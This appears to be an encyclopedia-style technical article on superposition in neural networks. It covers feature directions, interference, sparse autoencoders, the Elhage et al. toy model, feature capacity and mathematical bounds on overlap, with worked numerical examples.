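# Superposition and interference between features in neural network activations

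## What features, directions and interference are

In superposition, a layer of a neural network represents more properties of the input than the layer has dimensions. Each property has a direction in the space of the layer's outputs, and some directions overlap because there are more of them than dimensions. This overlap causes interference, so a reading of one property also picks up other properties that are present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that single neurons in large language models seem rarely to stand for one thing that a person could name, and superposition is one possible reason. Superposition is studied in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behavior from its internal parts.

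### Activation vectors and feature directions

A network processes its input in layers. For one input, say a word in a sentence, a layer produces a list of m numbers called the activation vector, written h. The number m is the layer's width. These m numbers fix a point in a space with m dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists widths of 768 for small language models such as GPT-1, 4,096 for Meta's Llama 2 7B and 18,432 for Google's PaLM.

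A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is in French" or "mentions a bridge", with a value that measures how strongly it is present. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of the term. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards defining a feature as a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. Their examples range from curves in an image to famous people.

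The usual picture of how features make up an activation vector is a sum. Feature i has a value f_i and a direction w_i, which is itself a list of m numbers. With d features in all,

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d.

For example, a layer of width 2 might have three features: "is in French" with direction w_1 = (1, 0), "mentions a bridge" with w_2 = (0, 1), and "is a question" with w_3 = (0.6, 0.8). A question in French that doesn't mention a bridge might have the values f_1 = 2, f_2 = 0 and f_3 = 1. Its activation vector is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

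The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work approximately like this. It concerns only the step from feature values to the activation vector. Earlier layers may use any amount of nonlinear computation to detect that a sentence is in French.

The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The result is only approximate. When Guha (2026) repeated the arithmetic in *Representational Capacity* with a language model's token vectors (a token is a word or a piece of one), "queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens but not the nearest, even with tokens containing "king" or "woman" left out. There are also outright exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes quantities that vary along curved surfaces and concepts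 that take up several dimensions at once. It is unclear how common these are.

### Overlap, and why wide layers have room

The dot product of two vectors measures how much they point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so w_1 · w_3 = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones (at right angles) and −1 for opposite ones. All three directions in the example have length 1, so their cosine similarities equal their dot products, which are 0 between French and bridge, 0.6 between French and question, and 0.8 between bridge and question.

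A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions that are exactly orthogonal to one another. In two dimensions, a third direction has to overlap heavily with at least one of the others. In thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be tiny, even between directions picked at random. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper on document search, contains a derivation of their typical size. If we rotate the space so that one of two random directions lies along the first axis, their cosine similarity is the first coordinate of the other direction. That direction has length 1, so the squares of its m coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/m. Positive and negative values are equally likely. The cosine similarity of two random directions therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m, and for large m it closely follows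 a bell curve.

The cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.036 in a layer of width m = 768, and 1/64, or about 0.016, when m = 4,096. In the wider layer, a cosine similarity of 0.3 is therefore about 19 standard deviations from the mean for random directions.

This is why so many nearly orthogonal directions fit. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, only about one of the five billion pairs will have a cosine similarity above 0.1 or below −0.1. Papers on superposition often justify this with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions without much distortion, but the lemma is weak at realistic widths. Luisto calculated that for m = 768 it guarantees only 13 directions with cosine similarities below about one third, although 768 exactly orthogonal ones exist. He estimates from simulations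 that between 1,000 and 100,000 directions fit at that width with similarities under 0.1.

Cosine similarities in trained networks need not match the random baseline. Guha measured them between token vectors in dozens of language models. In one group, mostly wide models, the similarities clustered tightly around zero, and much of the excess of high similarities came from related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". In the other group, mostly narrower models, the average similarity was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Luisto found an average of 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2 model. In such models, all the token vectors point partly in the same direction, so a similarity of 0.3 between two of them means very little. The 1/√m baseline is the right starting point for judging a cosine similarity, but one also has to check the model's own distribution.

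### Interference

A readout is any procedure that recovers a feature's value from the activation vector. The simplest takes the dot product of h with the feature's own direction. Putting the sum for h into that dot product splits it into two parts:

w_i · h = (w_i · w_i) f_i + the sum, over all other features j, of (w_i · w_j) f_j.

The term (w_i · w_i) f_i is the signal, which equals the feature's value when the direction has length 1. The rest is interference, to which each other feature contributes in proportion to its value and its overlap with feature i. For the French question above, with h = (2.6, 0.8), the readouts are as follows.

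| Feature | True value | Signal | Interference | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in French | 2 | 2 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Mentions a bridge | 0 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Is a question | 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 2.2 |

The readout reports a bridge where there is none, and for "is a question" the interference is larger than the signal.

A larger width m makes this interference much weaker. Suppose that k other features are active, each with value 1, along random directions of length 1. Their contributions are as often negative as positive and partly cancel, which leaves interference with a typical size of √(k/m). With 100 active features and a width of 4,096, that is about 0.16, against a signal of 1. With 30,000 active features it would be about 2.7, well above the signal. Interference therefore depends far more on how many features are active together than on how many exist. Features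 that are absent from most inputs are called sparse, and superposition depends on this sparsity.

The cancelling also depends on the directions being unrelated to which features occur together. If "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same texts and their directions overlap positively, each feature adds to the other's readout when the other is likely to be present. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this constructive interference.

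A network can also filter out interference. The standard tool is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the three directions in the plane were 120 degrees apart, every pair would have a cosine similarity of −0.5. An input with only the first feature active, at value 2, would give readouts of 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU would turn these into 2, 0 and 0, recovering all three feature values exactly from two dimensions. Errors return when features are active together. With values of 2, 1 and 0, the readouts become 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the second feature appears inactive. Shi and colleagues point out that if all three features are equally active, the directions cancel and h is zero, so no procedure can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

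Positive interference passes through a ReLU, so networks add a constant, called the bias, before applying the ReLU. A negative bias pushes small positive readouts below zero. In the example with 100 active features, a bias of −0.5 would zero the readouts of all but roughly one in 1,500 inactive features, but it would also cut an active feature's readout from 1 to 0.5.

### When features count as superposed

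Overlap alone is not enough for superposition, since directions can overlap so badly that nothing is recoverable. The definition of Prieto and colleagues therefore has two conditions, overlap and recoverability. A set of features is in superposition if every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with at least one other, and if a single decoder, meaning a readout for all the features together, recovers each of them to within a chosen tolerance. They measure recovery with

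R² = 1 − (average squared error of the readout) / (variance of the feature).

A perfect readout scores 1. A readout that ignores the activation vector and always answers with the feature's average scores 0.

The overlap condition applies to feature directions, regardless of how individual neurons respond. If two feature directions are orthogonal and lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features. But because the directions are orthogonal, the features don't interfere with each other and are not in superposition.

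The smallest case that meets both conditions has two features in a layer of width 1, and Shi and colleagues solve it completely. The features have opposite directions, +1 and −1, so h = f_1 − f_2, and each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A decoder with a ReLU reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). It errs only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², because h is then 0 and so are both outputs. R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), so the loss from sharing a dimension almost disappears as the features become rarer. For example, R² is about 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01.

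A linear readout, which can only take a weighted sum and add a constant, does far worse here. The best one has an R² of 0.5 for every p, however rare the features are. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish linear superposition, where a linear readout is good enough, from nonlinear superposition. This matters in practice because researchers often test for a feature by fitting a linear readout to activation vectors, and a poor score does not show that the feature is absent.

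Elhage and colleagues used "superposition" more loosely, for any representation with more features than dimensions. The two definitions mostly agree, but a layer can meet one and not the other. If a layer of width 100 represents only two features and they overlap, it meets the stricter definition when a decoder recovers them, but not the looser one. A layer with thousands of overlapping directions may still fail the recoverability condition, depending on the inputs, the decoder and the tolerance.

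### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy model, the researcher chooses the features and can look up their directions. In a trained language model, the researcher knows neither the features' values nor their directions, and has only a large collection of activation vectors to work with. The most common tool for estimating the features is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active parts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe the version they applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model.

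It has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector h and computes a value for each of n units, called latents, where n is usually much larger than m. The value of latent i is

a_i = ReLU(u_i · h + c_i),

where training sets the weights u_i and the bias c_i. The decoder gives each latent a direction v_i and adds these up to form a rebuilt vector

h′ = b + a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n.

This is the additive picture again, with latents in the place of features and a constant vector b added. The full set of latent directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

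loss = |h − h′|² + λ (a_1 |v_1| + a_2 |v_2| + … + a_n |v_n|).

The bars stand for length. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents and is weighted by the constant λ. The penalty includes the lengths |v_i| because training could otherwise avoid it by making every a_i tiny and every v_i long, while still rebuilding the same vector. On Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, out of as many as 34 million.

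The true feature values (2, 0, 1) exactly reconstruct the French question's activation vector, (2.6, 0.8), but so do the values (2.6, 0.8, 0), which would describe a French sentence that is about a bridge and is not a question. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is lower for the true values because they add up to 3 rather than 3.4. Choosing the values with the lower penalty is a rule of thumb that fails on some inputs. If the sentence really had been about a bridge, with values (2.6, 0.8, 0), the penalty would still have been lower for (2, 0, 1).

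A sparse autoencoder's latents are estimates of features, and good evaluation scores do not prove that the estimates are correct. In 2026, Shi and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely changed from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Earlier work

The mathematics is older than its use on language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), the psychologists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a small network to rebuild natural images from a few active elements at a time, a method called sparse coding. They compared the elements it learned with cells in the visual cortex of mammals, which respond to edges at a particular place and angle. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they examined codes with more elements than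 the input has dimensions, whose elements necessarily overlap. Ideally, sparse coding would minimize the number of active elements, but it usually minimizes the sum of their absolute values because that problem is much easier to solve. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) notes that the two problems have the same solution under certain conditions. A sparse autoencoder uses the same penalty, but its encoder needs only a single pass, while sparse coding solves a small optimization problem for every input.

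Work on compressed sensing in the 2000s showed that a list of d numbers with at most k nonzero entries can be recovered exactly from on the order of k log(d/k) suitable measurements, which may be far fewer than d. Random measurements are usually suitable. In superposition, the nonzero entries correspond to the active features, and the measurements correspond to the m coordinates of the activation vector.

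Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied these ideas to language. The word "tie" can mean a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but a standard word-vector model gives it a single vector. They argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with each sense weighted by its share of the word's occurrences. A sense that accounts for a tenth of the uses gets a weight of 0.1, so rare senses contribute little to the vector.

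To test this, they merged random pairs of unrelated words into invented words throughout a text collection, trained vectors for the invented words, and compared them with the predicted sums. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and trained vectors was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90 percent of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7. The agreement is strong, because the cosine similarity between random vectors with 300 dimensions, the number used here, has a standard deviation of only about 0.06.

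Arora and colleagues ran sparse coding on ordinary word vectors and found about 2,000 shared directions in the 300 dimensions. They represented each word with at most five of these directions. For "tie", the five lay near words for clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical cables and opera singers. The opera singers are a mistake, and they say such mistakes were common in the last one or two directions for a word. Allowing more than five directions per word mostly added noise.

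These word vectors are fixed, however. The senses of "tie" are mixed once, over a whole collection of text, whereas a modern network's activation vector changes with every input and contains whichever features are active. Elhage and colleagues studied such activation vectors in 2022, and acknowledged that their work drew on compressed sensing. They built networks small enough that the true features were known in advance, and looked at which directions training assigned to those features.

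## Five features in two dimensions: the 2022 toy model

A network with more features than dimensions can leave some features out or give features overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues built a very small network to find out when ordinary training leads to each outcome. The network compresses d feature values into m numbers and is trained to restore all d values from them.

### The data and the network

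The data are synthetic. Each feature value f_i is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The activation probability is p = 1 − S, so 90 percent sparsity means p = 0.1. The features are independent. Each also has an importance I_i, because some features help with a task more than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

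The network first computes h = Wf, where W is a matrix whose columns are the feature directions w_1 to w_d. This is the weighted sum of directions from the previous section. The network then reads the values back with the same directions, a bias for each feature and a ReLU:

f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

For a single feature, this means

f′_i = ReLU(|w_i|² f_i + the sum, over all other features j, of (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i),

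which is signal plus interference plus bias. Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimize the average of

loss = the sum, over all features i, of I_i (f_i − f′_i)².

The loss has no term for or against overlap. Directions overlap after training only if overlap helps to restore the values.

A trained direction with length near 1 means that the network represents the corresponding feature, and a length near 0 means that the network has dropped it. For a dropped feature, the output is the constant b_i. The best constant is the feature's average value, p/2, and the remaining error is the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4, or about 0.031 at p = 0.1.

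### The same network without the ReLU

As a baseline, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear version with no ReLU at the end. Adapting earlier work on linear networks, they wrote its loss, up to a constant factor, as

the sum over i of I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + the sum over all i ≠ j of I_j (w_i · w_j)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, which "Toy Models of Superposition" calls the feature benefit. The second sum is the penalty for interference.

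In a linear network, the benefit of representing an extra feature never exceeds the loss from interference. With three equally important features in two dimensions, dropping one gives a loss of 1. Placing all three 120 degrees apart with length 1 makes the first sum zero, but each of the six ordered pairs adds 0.25, for a loss of 1.5. Shortening the directions to a squared length of 2/3 reduces the loss to 3 × (1/3)² + 6 × (1/3)² = 1, the same as dropping a feature. If one feature matters less than the other two, dropping it is strictly better.

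The linear network therefore keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. It does so at every level of sparsity, because sparsity only rescales its loss. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) found something similar in a variant without biases, where the best linear network and the best network without overlap have losses of the same order.

### What happened as sparsity rose

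With the ReLU in place, the outcome depends on sparsity. For five features of different importance in two dimensions, training gave the following arrangements.

| Sparsity | Activation probability p | Arrangement | Features dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | The two most important features at right angles | 3 |
| 80% | 0.2 | The four most important features in two antipodal pairs | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | All five features in a pentagon | 0 |

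The two features in an antipodal pair point in opposite directions. The two pairs lie at right angles to each other, so each feature interferes with only one other. In the pentagon, each feature interferes with all four others.

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the first was almost 900 times as important as the last. On dense data the network kept the five most important features, as the linear network did. As sparsity increased, the less important features began to share dimensions in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones still had a dimension each. At high sparsity every feature shared dimensions, and other shapes replaced the pairs. The results were essentially the same with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

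These results are easy to reproduce. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated the basic experiments and reported them in comments published with the paper. A 2026 replication, *The Signs Were Always There*, reports 16 or 17 represented features in 5 dimensions and 41 to 46 in 20 dimensions. In 5 dimensions, the cosine similarities between represented features averaged 0.33 in absolute value, slightly below the 0.375 expected for random directions. Packing features this tightly causes a lot of interference, and the network depends on sparsity and the ReLU to keep it harmless.

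### Why the ReLU makes the difference

The loss is an average over inputs with no active features, one active feature, two and so on. With five features, about 26 percent of inputs have two or more active features when p = 0.2, and about 8 percent do when p = 0.1. As features become rarer, the loss depends more and more on inputs with a single active feature.

Suppose only feature i is active, with value 1. Its own readout is |w_i|² + b_i, and the readout for every other feature j is ReLU(w_i · w_j + b_j), which should be 0. If w_i · w_j is negative and b_j is not positive, the ReLU makes this readout exactly 0, so negative interference adds nothing to the loss on these inputs. In the linear network, negative interference adds as much to the loss as positive interference, so only the network with a ReLU gains from antipodal pairs.

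In a pentagon, some interference is positive. Each feature has two neighbors at 72 degrees, with a cosine similarity of 0.31, and two more distant features at 144 degrees, with a cosine similarity of −0.81. When one feature is active with value 1 and the feature vectors have length 1, the ReLU sets the outputs of the distant pair to 0, but the outputs of both neighbors are 0.31 instead of 0. A negative bias can remove this interference too, but it also lowers the active feature's output. Longer feature vectors can compensate for that. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, an active feature of value 1 has an output of 1, and its neighbors have outputs of 0.

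This works perfectly for yes/no features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three steps for such features: subtract a little from every readout, apply the ReLU and rescale the result. But the features in the toy model can take any value between 0 and 1. With the numbers above, a feature with value 0.5 would give a readout of 0.28, and any value below 0.31 would give 0. The trained pentagons were a compromise, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

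If every represented feature has length 1, all importances are equal and the biases are zero, training only has to minimize the interference term. It does this by spreading the features out as points on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere. This spreading explains why regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons appear.

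### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off between dropping and sharing can be worked out exactly for the smallest case from the previous section, two yes/no features with directions +1 and −1. The ReLU readout misses both features when both are active, which happens with probability p², so the total expected error is 2p².

The alternative is to store one feature exactly and always output 0 for the other, which gives a loss of p. Shi and colleagues note that outputting the dropped feature's average instead reduces the loss to p(1 − p).

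| Arrangement and readout | Total error | At p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Both features stored, ReLU readout | 2p² | 0.005 |
| Both features stored, best linear readout | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |
| One feature dropped, answer 0 | p | 0.05 |
| One feature dropped, answer with its average | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |

At p = 0.05, sharing the dimension cuts the error roughly tenfold. Sharing gives a lower error than answering 0 whenever p is below 1/2, and a lower error than answering the average whenever p is below 1/3.

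With the best linear readout, sharing a dimension between two features gives the same total error as storing one perfectly and dropping the other. In a linear readout of f_1, f_2 acts as noise with the same variance as the signal, so the readout can explain only half of the variance of f_1. The same holds for f_2, so the total variance explained equals that of one feature. This is why R² was 1/2 in the previous section and why the second and last rows have the same error.

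### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues mapped this choice for features of unequal importance, again with values between 0 and 1. They gave the first feature an importance of 1, varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activation probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. They call the map a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. In one region the network drops the second feature, in another it uses the dimension only for the second feature, and in the third it represents both features in the dimension as an antipodal pair.

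They also calculated the loss of each arrangement directly. The boundary is simple to derive if a dropped feature's output is its average. In an antipodal pair, when both features are active, each readout is wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. If the second feature has importance I, sharing therefore costs (1 + I)p²/6, and dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4). For I up to 1, sharing is cheaper when

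p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

Two equally important features should share a dimension if p is below about 0.57. If the second is a tenth as important as the first, they should share only if p is below 0.16. The loss curves for sharing and not sharing cross at the threshold, where the best arrangement changes abruptly from one to the other.

The calculation compares only a few candidate arrangements, and others are possible. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without biases. He found another arrangement, in which the two features have nearly the same direction, when sparsity is low and both features are important. Both outputs are then close to the average of the two feature values. If both features are always active, the total error is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one of them. Adding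 a bias would also reduce the error from dropping a feature to 1/12, so when both features are always active, sharing a direction is better only because the network has no biases.

Shi and colleagues add that the trained half of the phase diagram shows the solutions training reached, which may not be the best possible ones. Elhage and colleagues drew a second diagram for three features in two dimensions, but its calculated half left out one obvious candidate, the triangle.

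### Three directions at 120 degrees

As the previous section showed, the triangle restores a single active feature exactly but makes errors when several are active together. For yes/no features, two active ones each read 0.5, which gives a total error of 0.5. If all three are active, every readout is 0 and the error is 3. With activation probability p, the expected error is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

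At p = 0.05 this is 0.0039. The other way to fit three features into two dimensions without dropping any is to put two in an antipodal pair and give the third its own dimension, which gives a loss of 2p², or 0.005. The triangle has the lower loss whenever p is below 1/3. It spreads the interference over three pairs of features, and when two features are active together, the error is smaller than in an antipodal pair.

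Failures with two active features differ in kind from failures with three. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colors. If red, green and blue are the three directions, a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) has the same activation vector as a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3), because adding the same amount of all three colors doesn't change the vector. No readout can tell the two apart. But if at most two of the three are ever present, the activation vector determines the color.

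The toy model's readout is too simple to make use of this. In the earlier example with values of 2, 1 and 0, that readout lost the second feature. A readout that subtracts the smallest of the three dot products (1.5, 0 and −1.5) from each, then divides the results by 1.5, recovers 2, 1 and 0 exactly.

### Feature capacity

The examples suggest that a feature can have a whole dimension, part of one or none. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call this fraction the feature's capacity and define it as

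C_i = |w_i|⁴ / (the sum, over all features j, of (w_i · w_j)²).

The sum includes j = i. If w_i is orthogonal to all other directions, the j = i term is the only nonzero one and the capacity is 1. Every overlap with another direction makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. A dropped feature has capacity 0 by convention. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity dimensionality.

For directions of length 1, a feature's capacity is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of its squared cosine similarities with all other features. In an antipodal pair, the only other feature has a cosine similarity of −1, so the capacity is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, the other two features each have a cosine similarity of −1/2, so the capacity is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a pentagon, the squared cosine similarities are about 0.095 for each of the two neighbors and 0.655 for each of the two distant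 features. These add up to 1.5, so the capacity is 1/2.5 = 2/5.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 3 |

In each case the total equals the number of dimensions, and it can never be larger. To prove this, let G = WᵀW be the table of all dot products, and let g_i be its row i. The capacity of feature i is then C_i = G_ii² / |g_i|². The rows of G lie in a space of at most m dimensions. Let e_i be the list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and let q_i be its projection onto that space. Since g_i lies in the space, G_ii = e_i · g_i = q_i · g_i, which is at most |q_i| |g_i|. So C_i is at most |q_i|². The values of |q_i|² sum over all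 features to the dimension of the space, so the capacities add up to at most m.

Scherlis and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, the capacity C_i is the squared correlation between the feature and its plain dot-product readout, with no ReLU. The capacity of 1/2 in an antipodal pair is therefore the same as the linear R² of 1/2 found above. A linear readout of this kind cannot profit from superposition, because the squared correlations add up to at most m however the directions are arranged. Once they reach that total, one can rise only if another falls. This limit does not apply to the ReLU readout, so a low capacity does not by itself mean that a feature is hard to recover.

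### The shapes in larger networks

Elhage and colleagues measured capacities in networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the average stayed at half a dimension per feature because almost all features formed antipodal pairs. At other levels of sparsity, individual capacities clustered at the fractions in the table. Doubling the width doubled the number of features represented, as long as there were many more features than dimensions.

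The shapes are small because the features split into groups that are orthogonal to one another. Five features in three dimensions, for example, could form a double pyramid with a triangular base. The three features of the triangle interfere only with one another, and each had a measured capacity of 2/3. The other two form an antipodal pair at right angles to the triangle, and each had a capacity of 1/2, whereas one might expect all five to have 3/5. Small groups have an advantage because fewer features can interfere with any given one, which leaves fewer ways for several errors to add up.

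Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues explain part of this pattern in *Spectral Superposition* (2026). They trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, at widths from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 99 percent. The capacities added up to approximately m throughout, with slight shortfalls at high sparsity. They also proved that if the total is exactly m, the features must fall into mutually orthogonal groups, each spread evenly over its own dimensions. All the shapes in the table have this structure. The proof allows groups of any size, so it does not explain why the groups in the toy model are small.

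Unequal features distort the shapes. Elhage and colleagues started from a regular pentagon of five equally important features, each active with probability 0.05, and changed the probability for one of them. The other four moved away from it when it was active more often and closer when it was active less often. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the other four formed two antipodal pairs and the rare feature was left without a direction, even though it was still as important as the others whenever it occurred.

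### Which features get a whole dimension

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a limited total, m, to be divided among the features. If more capacity for a feature always lowers the loss, the network does best by giving each small amount of capacity to the feature with the largest marginal gain, meaning the one for which it lowers the loss most, until the total is used up. Features that share dimensions must end up with the same marginal gain, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal gain is still above this common level at capacity 1, and no capacity if its marginal gain is below that level even at capacity 0.

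A different toy model gives exact numbers. It has to calculate v_1 f_1² + v_2 f_2² + … + v_d f_d² instead of restoring its input, and it has only m neurons, each of which squares the input it receives. The weight v_i is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The results depend on importance and on the kurtosis κ, which is the average of f_i⁴. The kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. For a feature that is active with probability p and whose active values are spread evenly around zero, κ = 9/(5p), so rarer features have a higher kurtosis.

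In this model, the marginal gain for a feature with capacity C increases with

g = (κ − 1) v_i / ((κ − 3) C + 2).

If κ is above 3, g falls as C grows. The first part of a feature's capacity is then the most valuable, so it is best to divide dimensions among features. If κ is below 3, g rises with C, so it is best to give one feature a full dimension before giving any capacity to the next. The m most important features then get a dimension each and the others get nothing. With uniformly distributed values, the switch between these two cases occurs at p = 0.6.

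For κ above 3, let λ be the common level of g, set so that the capacities add up to m. At C = 1, g equals v_i, and at C = 0 it equals (κ − 1)v_i/2. There are three cases, depending on whether λ is below, between or above these two values.

- A feature gets a whole dimension if v_i is at least λ.
- It gets a share if v_i is between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ.
- It gets nothing if v_i is below 2λ/(κ − 1).

With p = 0.1, κ is 18, and the upper end of the range for sharing is 8.5 times its lower end. In a model with six features in three dimensions, where five features have importance 1, each feature gets half a dimension if the sixth also has importance 1. The sixth gets a whole dimension if its importance is at least about 2.1, and nothing if its importance is below about 0.18.

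Scherlis and colleagues compared these results with those from Elhage and colleagues' network. Both models give whole dimensions to features that matter much more than the rest, at least when there are few surplus features, and neither represents the least important ones. However, the older model has a large region where capacities stay at 1/2, which the quadratic model lacks. With six features in three dimensions, one feature still shared a dimension in the older model even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. The threshold of κ = 3 is exact for the quadratic model, but there is no reason to expect the same threshold in other models.

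### Thousands of features

Toy models with only a few dimensions may behave differently from wide ones. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained Elhage and colleagues' network with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the width. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with clear directions and one with almost none, although all had identical statistics. The represented features always outnumbered the dimensions. As the width grew, more features joined the first group, and at a critical width the network represented all of them.

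Below the critical width, the loss fell slowly because most of it came from features the network had dropped. Above that width, the loss came from interference and fell roughly in proportion to 1/m. Guo and colleagues predicted both the loss and the number of represented features fairly well by treating the represented directions as if they were random, without assuming pentagons or antipodal pairs. The tradeoff between dropping features and allowing interference therefore seems to carry over to wide networks better than the particular shapes do.

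### Neurons and computation

The basic toy model cannot be used to study polysemantic neurons because the axes of its hidden layer have no special role. Rotating all its directions together leaves every dot product, and therefore every output, unchanged. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues also added a ReLU to the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when p was above about 0.5. For p between about 0.2 and 0.5, three neurons represented one feature each, while the other two shared three features. Between 0.05 and 0.08, every neuron was polysemantic.

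"Toy Models of Superposition" also tests whether a network can compute with features in superposition, instead of merely storing them. A network with 40 hidden neurons was trained to output the absolute values of 100 features, each ranging from −1 to 1. A dedicated circuit needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative ones, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. On dense data, each neuron served a single feature. When each feature had only a 0.001 probability of being nonzero, every neuron served many features, and the network still produced useful approximations of the absolute values. Absolute value is a very simple function, though, and each output depends on just one input.

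### What the model assumes

In the main experiments the features are independent, while in real data many features occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features were arranged differently even in the toy model. The toy network is also trained to restore every feature value, weighted by an importance that the researchers chose, but a layer in a language model only has to pass on what later layers use. Nobody knows the importance or directions of a language model's features in advance.

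Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in some trained networks and suggested that it may also occur in practice. They expected superposition itself, and the mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real networks. They were much less certain about the geometric shapes, which they thought might be partly a peculiarity of the toy model. They also did not want to speculate on how much interference contributes in practice to the errors that small, deliberate changes to an input can cause.

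## How many features can be read back: the proved limits

A trained toy model shows one arrangement of feature directions but doesn't rule out better ones, and at realistic widths nobody can try them all. Mathematical bounds can rule them out because they hold for every arrangement. Suppose a single layer of width m has d features, at most k of which are active on any input, and each feature has a linear readout that uses the same weights for every input. How wide must the layer be for all d readouts to be accurate?

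### Overlap that no arrangement avoids

The total overlap of d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d larger than m, has a minimum:

the sum, over all i ≠ j, of (w_i · w_j)² ≥ d(d − m)/m.

The proof uses G = WᵀW, the table of all dot products between the directions. Its d diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions have only m coordinates. The squared entries of G have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when m eigenvalues equal d/m and the rest are zero, which gives d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal shows that the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least d(d − m)/m.

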